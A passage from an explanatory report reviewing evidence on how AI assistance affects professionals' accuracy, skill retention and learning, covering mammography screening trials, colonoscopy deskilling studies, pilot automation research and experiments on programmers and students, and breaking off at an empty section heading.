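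Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The effect may differ in size in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers.

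An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the results suggest that readers take the absence of a mark as evidence that there is no cancer.

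People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell about as much in both cases. Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it, since even physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors.

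Better AI can make reviewers less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite *Falling asleep at the wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, who gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI evaluated the résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those with a deliberately imperfect one. An organisation could therefore get worse decisions after upgrading its AI. If better AI generally makes reviewers less careful, d falls as e falls, and the model above overstates the benefit of human review for very accurate systems.

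Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI for a task, the less critical thinking they reported doing. This fits the recruiters' behaviour, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone's work got worse. Some of the confidence may have been deserved, and it is reasonable to spend less effort checking a tool on a task that it does well. The danger is that people will trust the AI more than its accuracy on the task justifies.

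### People discount right advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Margondai and colleagues also report that when Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, the radiologists' performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. For example, if a radiologist sees a faint shadow and the AI rates the scan as suspicious, she may count this as two pieces of evidence when both come from the same shadow.

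*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) does not clearly show doctors ignoring good advice, though it is often cited as an example of this. In the trial, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the plausible effect of access to GPT-4 ranged from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92 per cent.

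The gap between the physicians' 76 per cent and GPT-4's 92 per cent may have arisen because the physicians dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure whether they did. Their prompts may instead have produced worse suggestions. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and a third of them had used a language model at most once before. The 92 per cent also does not show that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians, because clinicians had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down.

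In a later study, *From Tool to Teammate*, some of the same researchers tested a way of closing the gap (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). They had 70 clinicians paste whole cases of the same kind into a customised version of GPT-4, which removed most of the difficulty of writing a prompt. The AI gave its own assessment and set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85 per cent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers.

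When clinicians revised their work, with the AI in effect checking them, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Showing the AI's advice first did no harm either, despite the worry that clinicians would anchor on it. But the AI was usually right on these cases, and anchoring on good advice helps. The trial provides little evidence about what would happen with an AI that was often wrong.

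The AI also seems to have been anchored by the clinicians' answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but it seems from the transcripts that it did not always do so. An organisation that wants a second opinion should therefore withhold the first from whoever gives the second, whether that is a person or an AI. Even with the better workflow, clinicians who used the AI did not score higher than the AI alone, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90 per cent in one place and 87 per cent in another.

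GPT-4 did help physicians in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients' care, which often have no clear right answer, and the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

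### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The rate of false positives, in which doctors recall a woman who turns out not to have cancer, did not differ significantly. Radiologists with AI did 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group.

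Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a workflow in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Readers could see the score throughout, but they first read the images without the AI's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then looked again with the suspicious areas marked. They were told to recall the women in the highest 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

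To check whether radiologists were missing more cancers as well as finding more at screening, researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI workflow non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The plausible range ran from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the workflow met this criterion, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

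This result is relevant to the eye-tracking study. If radiologists had relaxed whenever the AI gave a low score, many of the cancers they overlooked should have surfaced later as interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because of a low score, but the AI's benefits at least offset those misses.

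The workflow may have succeeded because the radiologist read every examination herself, rather than approving a finished diagnosis from the AI, and because the AI marked places on the image that she could inspect in seconds. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a fluent answer takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

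The AI also selected the examinations where a second radiologist would be most useful. In earlier studies that applied the same AI to past examinations, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. Selecting examinations this way applies the review model case by case, because a second look is worth more where a mistake is more likely. The readers were also experts, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. But the trial tested all these features together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

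MASAI is consistent with both meta-analyses, which also found that AI improves human performance. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, but not with AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It covered one reading centre and one AI system, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The AI group had more cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue (68 against 45), though about half of the increase was in the high-grade form.

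Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar, although these studies did not randomise women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives and radiologists' workload fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was almost the same. Results outside mammography are less consistent. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, but Margondai and colleagues cite another trial of the same kind of AI that found no benefit.

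### Measuring whether a check helps

Some systems may not need a person to check each output. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist reviewing its results. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease. Both figures met the targets set for the trial with the US regulator. A specialist's review might have improved these figures or made them worse. Finding out would require comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, but most experiments don't test the AI alone.

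To work out whether human review is worthwhile, an organisation needs to know how often its AI is wrong, which reviewers are badly placed to judge. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well a model performs across a population. Judging that requires someone to collect the outcomes and test the system as a whole.

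The organisation also needs to know how good its reviewers are. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work and measuring how many of them reviewers detect. This estimates d, which would be useful even where the law requires a human reviewer. But it doesn't measure f, and a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The organisation must therefore also give reviewers outputs that it knows are right and count how many they change.

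## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

Tests with planted errors show how good reviewers are now, but not whether they will be as good after another year of working with AI. Finding that out requires measuring how well experienced people perform without AI, both before and after they get used to working with it. Few studies do this, and most of them concern colonoscopy, where a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

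### Why adenoma detection matters

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and a doctor who finds one during a colonoscopy can remove it. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death*, studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors, whose rates ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth for detection had about half the risk of later bowel cancer of those whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk.

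At face value, Corley and colleagues' estimate implies that a doctor whose detection rate fell by six points would expose patients to about 20 per cent more risk (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20). But they compared different doctors, and those who find more adenomas may differ in other ways. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in the rates of 789 Polish doctors. Among doctors who started below 26 per cent, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not. For doctors who started above 26 per cent, improvement made no detectable difference. A fall therefore probably matters most when it takes a doctor below about 26 per cent.

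The measure is also crude, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with five large ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the extra adenomas doctors find with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and the system then switched itself on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-off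 days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

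Randomisation determined which days had AI, but it did not balance the patients seen in early 2022 with those seen the previous autumn. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall in adenoma detection more striking. However, the later patients were also slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which would tend to lower detection, and the analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. In January 2022 Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

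Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or rushed. Withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, would have helped to test this, but the researchers did not have them.

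The secondary outcomes are less alarming than the main result. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the true change may be zero. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. This is only weak reassurance, because the study was small and the plausible change ranges from a fall of about half to a rise of about half.

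The fall was also uneven. Most of the doctors did worse and only four did better. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter is followed by an ordinary one. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the doctors as a group had had an unusually good autumn.

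With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 colonoscopies, which is better than on AI-off days but, puzzlingly, no better than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think randomised trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit. Doctors in such trials often work both with and without AI, and if using it makes them worse on the days without it, the comparison will make AI look better than it is. Alternatively, something else about early 2022, such as the patients or the workload, may have lowered detection on every day. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

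### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Deskilling comes from lack of practice, but these doctors still performed 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits instead.

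Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is closer to a change of habit than the word "deskilling" suggests. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less widely when the AI is off. Strictly speaking, this isn't automation bias, because there is no suggestion to accept. The patient is no better off whichever it is, but a habit might disappear after a reminder, whereas a lost skill would take time to rebuild.

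In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study gives it little support, since it did not find that the doctors had become better at anything else.

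The Polish researchers had told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, calling the work hypothesis-generating and saying that the field needed good clinical studies to establish whether the effect was real. They also agreed with another letter that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to see and were excluded from the study's detection rate. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

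### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors performed after AI was taken away. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial. The other seven were less experienced and found more polyps while using AI.

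The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

A rate of 28.3 per cent is odds of about 0.395. Multiplying those odds by 0.76 and 1.12, the ends of the interval, and converting back to percentages gives rates of about 23 and 31 per cent. The result is compatible with a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. The trial makes a lasting loss of six points unlikely, but it can't exclude a loss of three or four, which would still matter to patients.

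This odds ratio adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, the experienced doctors saw fewer people for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, a group in which they found a polyp about half the time. This would tend to lower the final rate, so the doctors may have kept their skill slightly better than the figures suggest. But there were only six experienced doctors, of whom three found polyps more often after AI than before it and three less often.

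A more serious limitation is that AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and report that some found its sound signal especially disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have kept searching for themselves, so their skill was unlikely to fade. The trial may be better evidence about people who keep working as before than about people who come to depend on a system.

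### The Japanese study and the differences in design

Pedersen and colleagues propose that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, and the Norwegian design could easily have hidden a brief dip, because the final-phase result pools about 174 colonoscopies per experienced doctor. But the trial never measured the doctors' unassisted performance during the AI phase, so it cannot show that their performance dipped at all.

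A Japanese study is evidence against timing as the whole explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the rooms had AI, so the doctors switched between working with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did. The journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. After matching patients with similar characteristics, the researchers analysed 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without.

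They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls with the result of each procedure, so a change in performance appears as a change in slope. When working without AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before its introduction continued to improve, while those who had started below 25 per cent did not change significantly.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial | Japanese study |
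|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye | Adenoma detection, tracked over successive procedures |
| Use of AI when researchers measured unassisted work | On other days | None, after removal | In other rooms |
| Timing | Three months before AI and three months after | Before and after a phase with AI, about ten months apart on average for experienced doctors | Three years |
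| Unassisted result | Fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent | 28.3 and 27.2 per cent (experienced doctors) | No decline |

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* overstates the Japanese work by calling it the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. The study covered a single centre and its authors included developers of the AI, as the editorial notes. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could conceal a loss due to AI. The editorial wrongly says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were experienced.

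The matching may not have made the patients comparable either. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues point out that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. They attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. They are probably right, but then such differences could also have affected the trend in detection.

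Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is unlikely. A smaller loss, or a temporary one on days when the AI is off, remains quite possible. All three studies tested narrow systems that mark growths on a screen while the doctor does everything else. A language model that writes an analysis takes over much more of the work, and the closest evidence about that kind of automation comes from aviation.

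### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded how well the pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and height. They also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight.

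The pilots had mostly kept their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the relevant automation off. They sometimes did worse with some automation on than when flying entirely by hand. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they still had computer guidance on how to steer, but in only 2 of 32 without it.

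Their reasoning about the flight held up less well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. When navigating without the flight computer, the pilots missed an assigned height in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head was "flat-out intellectual work".

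Casner and colleagues describe an older study with a similar result. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly. Bainbridge worried about the loss of both manual skill and knowledge in process control. The pilot studies suggest that the loss of knowledge is the greater danger, at least for people who have learned the manual skill thoroughly.

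Staying mentally involved may help. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9 per cent of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks. But wandering attention may not have caused the loss, since a pilot with a weaker grasp of navigation might also find it duller to watch.

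The study is also weaker evidence of deskilling than its reputation suggests. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. None of the 16 pilots had recently practised the older radio-based navigation they were tested on, so some of the errors may show only that people forget a method they no longer use.

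With those limits, the comparison with pilots fits office work better than it fits colonoscopy. Like a pilot watching the flight computer, an analyst who receives a finished forecast relies on a system to track the situation and work out the next step, and she has to notice when it goes wrong. But a pilot's automation follows a route that the crew has entered and can check against a chart. A language model may choose the method as well as carry it out, so the analyst has less to check its answer against. Her advantage over the pilot is that she can usually stop and look something up.

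### The calculator comparison

People who think the worry is exaggerated often mention calculators. They argue that people got worse at long division but gained time for more useful things, and were right to accept the exchange. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the redistribution of skills in medicine to what happened with "calculators and autopilot". If the comparison holds, a measured loss of skill is not in itself a reason for concern.

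The letter contains no data on calculators, so the comparison is best read as an argument about which skill losses are worth accepting. The argument is a good one, because an analyst who forgets how to fit a forecasting model by hand may have lost nothing the hospital needs. Keeping every skill that a machine has made unnecessary would be wasteful, and an organisation that treated every decline in skill as a failure would never get the full benefit of its tools.

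Trading skill for a tool works with calculators because they hardly ever get a sum wrong. The user still decides which sum to do, and most errors come from pressing the wrong key, which a rough estimate will often reveal. An AI system can make a plausible mistake even when the user has asked the right question, and spotting it may require the skill that the system has replaced. The comparison with calculators is stronger for tasks where an AI is nearly as reliable as one. It is weakest where errors are hard to see and still common enough to matter, because people then need the skill to check the AI's work.

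An organisation has made a good exchange if people using the tool do better than they did before it arrived, by enough to outweigh what they lose when it is off. The Polish doctors don't clearly meet this standard. Even with AI, they found adenomas slightly less often than before, although the adjusted difference could be due to chance and the patients had changed. A calculator, however, plainly makes people better at arithmetic than they were with pencil and paper.

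### How to measure deskilling

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. A comparison group is essential, because unassisted performance can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If U is the unassisted detection rate, the loss due to AI is

(U before − U after) for the AI group − (U before − U after) for the comparison group

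Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI group's rate falls from 28 to 23 per cent, while the comparison group's rate falls from 28 to 26 per cent because the patients are younger. Subtracting the comparison group's two-point fall from the AI group's five-point fall leaves three points attributable to AI. The Polish study had no comparison group that never used AI, so this calculation was not possible.

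A crossover trial can understate lasting skill loss because doctors who use AI first may start the period without it already weakened, making the two periods look more alike than they should. A better design would keep some doctors off AI throughout and test everyone before the trial, while the AI group is still using the system, in the first days after it is withdrawn, and again some weeks later. A drop in performance that vanished within days would suggest a habit of inattention, while one that lasted for weeks would look more like lost skill. The researchers could also tell a random half of the doctors that their unassisted detection was under review; if those doctors recovered at once, the problem was reduced effort.

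By a standard calculation, such a trial would need about 1,900 unassisted colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 24 per cent. In practice it would need more, because procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Recruiting more doctors would help more than recording hundreds of extra procedures from the same six. Researchers should also record withdrawal times and advanced adenomas, to tell whether the doctors were hurrying and whether the growths they missed were dangerous.

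An ordinary employer can't run a trial on that scale, but it can do what van de Sande and colleagues suggest for hospitals and audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. There is little evidence of this kind about experienced staff outside medicine and aviation. METR's trials with programmers came close to providing it, but they measured how AI affected speed, not whether the programmers' unassisted work got worse over time. Many developers are reluctant to give up AI, which shows that they like working with it but doesn't establish that they have lost the ability to work alone.

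In randomly chosen weeks, the hospital could have each analyst forecast the coming week's admissions before seeing the AI's figure, and later score both forecasts against actual admissions. Weekly forecasts would give far more results than a single forecast each January. But the scores would mainly measure whether the analyst could take over during an outage. The hospital would have to test separately whether she would notice a faulty AI forecast, as Casner and colleagues did when they gave pilots a false instrument reading as well as asking them to fly the plane.

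## Do newcomers learn the job when AI helps them do it?

Never-skilling is harder to spot than deskilling because a newcomer has no record of unassisted work to compare against. If the AI system produces every forecast from the new graduate's first week at the hospital, her results may look fine even though she never learns to make a forecast herself.

### Performance in practice and lasting learning

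Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone can do while practising with whatever help is available, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they can do that carries over to new problems. A trainee who copies worked answers performs perfectly but may learn almost nothing, while one who makes mistakes and corrects them may learn a lot. Not every difficulty is useful, though, and a graduate who spends a day repairing a corrupted file learns little about forecasting.

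Measuring learning, like measuring deskilling, takes unassisted tests and a comparison group that doesn't use AI. Newcomers usually improve with or without AI, so any harm from it may show up only as slower improvement. Suppose trainees who use AI raise their unassisted test scores from 40 to 55 per cent, while trainees who work without it go from 40 to 65. AI has reduced the first group's improvement by ten points, but a manager who saw only that group would see a 15-point gain and conclude that AI was helping.

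A test taken minutes after practice partly measures what people remember from the last half-hour, and perhaps their frustration at losing the AI. A test a week later is better evidence of lasting learning, but few researchers have run one.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came close to testing on-the-job learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. Everyone could use written instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

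The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). AI did help people finish, since all 26 programmers with it completed both features, compared with 22 of the 26 without.

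The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they plausibly attribute the gap to the errors people ran into during the task. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people the concepts that the quiz covered.

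More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. They were new to Trio but not to programming. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that the result isn't limited to experienced programmers, but four people are too few to show much about beginners. The participants also had less reason to learn than an employee would. They received a flat fee for an hour's work, and although they knew a quiz was coming, the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would have lasted.

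From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
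| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the average was about 69 per cent for the top three rows and about 33 per cent for the bottom three, so the overall average of 50 describes very few people. Half of the AI users learned about as much as people without AI, and the other half learned far less.

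The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that trainees should simply ask for explanations. Someone who already half understands a concept is better placed to ask a good question about it. The four who relied on AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, so they may have been struggling from the start. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary claims that the way people used AI caused the difference in their scores.

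### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this problem by varying the kind of help people got. The study involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam on similar ones without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with textbooks and notes only. Others had a chat tool based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor that was also based on GPT-4. The researchers had given this tutor correct solutions and common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

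The ordinary chat tool raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores almost unchanged. These percentages are relative to the low scores of students without AI. Bastani and colleagues report that those students averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the 17 per cent fall was about five points.

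The guided tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it didn't improve exam results. An employer that chose such a tool for its trainees based on their practice scores would badly overestimate how much they were learning.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the ordinary tool harmed learning mainly because students used it as a "crutch". The tool was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But students did not do detectably worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 had often reasoned through incorrectly. If the researchers are right, a more accurate model would not remove the harm and might increase it, because students would have less reason to work anything out themselves.

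The guided tutor differed from the ordinary one in accuracy and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints. The exam also came in the same session as the practice.

### People who stop trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on whether people give up sooner after using AI, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

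| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it. People who couldn't solve the problems themselves could have AI solve them. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap was six points rather than 17. In that experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

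Liu and colleagues asked the people given AI in the second experiment how they had used it. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent in the group that never had AI. The Trio programmers split in a similar way. But the 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all got 89 per cent right, and access to a tool they did not use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems in the earlier test did not show it, and the same could be true of people who ask for hints.

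These experiments are less relevant to never-skilling than the Trio study is. The participants in the second experiment had already shown that they could do simple fractions, and people don't lose that ability in 15 minutes. More likely, some had got used to quick answers and no longer felt like making the effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. That is closer to the change of habit that may explain the Polish colonoscopy results than to a failure to learn. It could still matter for newcomers, because a trainee who gives up sooner gets less practice. Nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts beyond the session or builds up with daily use.

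### Learners who kept their gains

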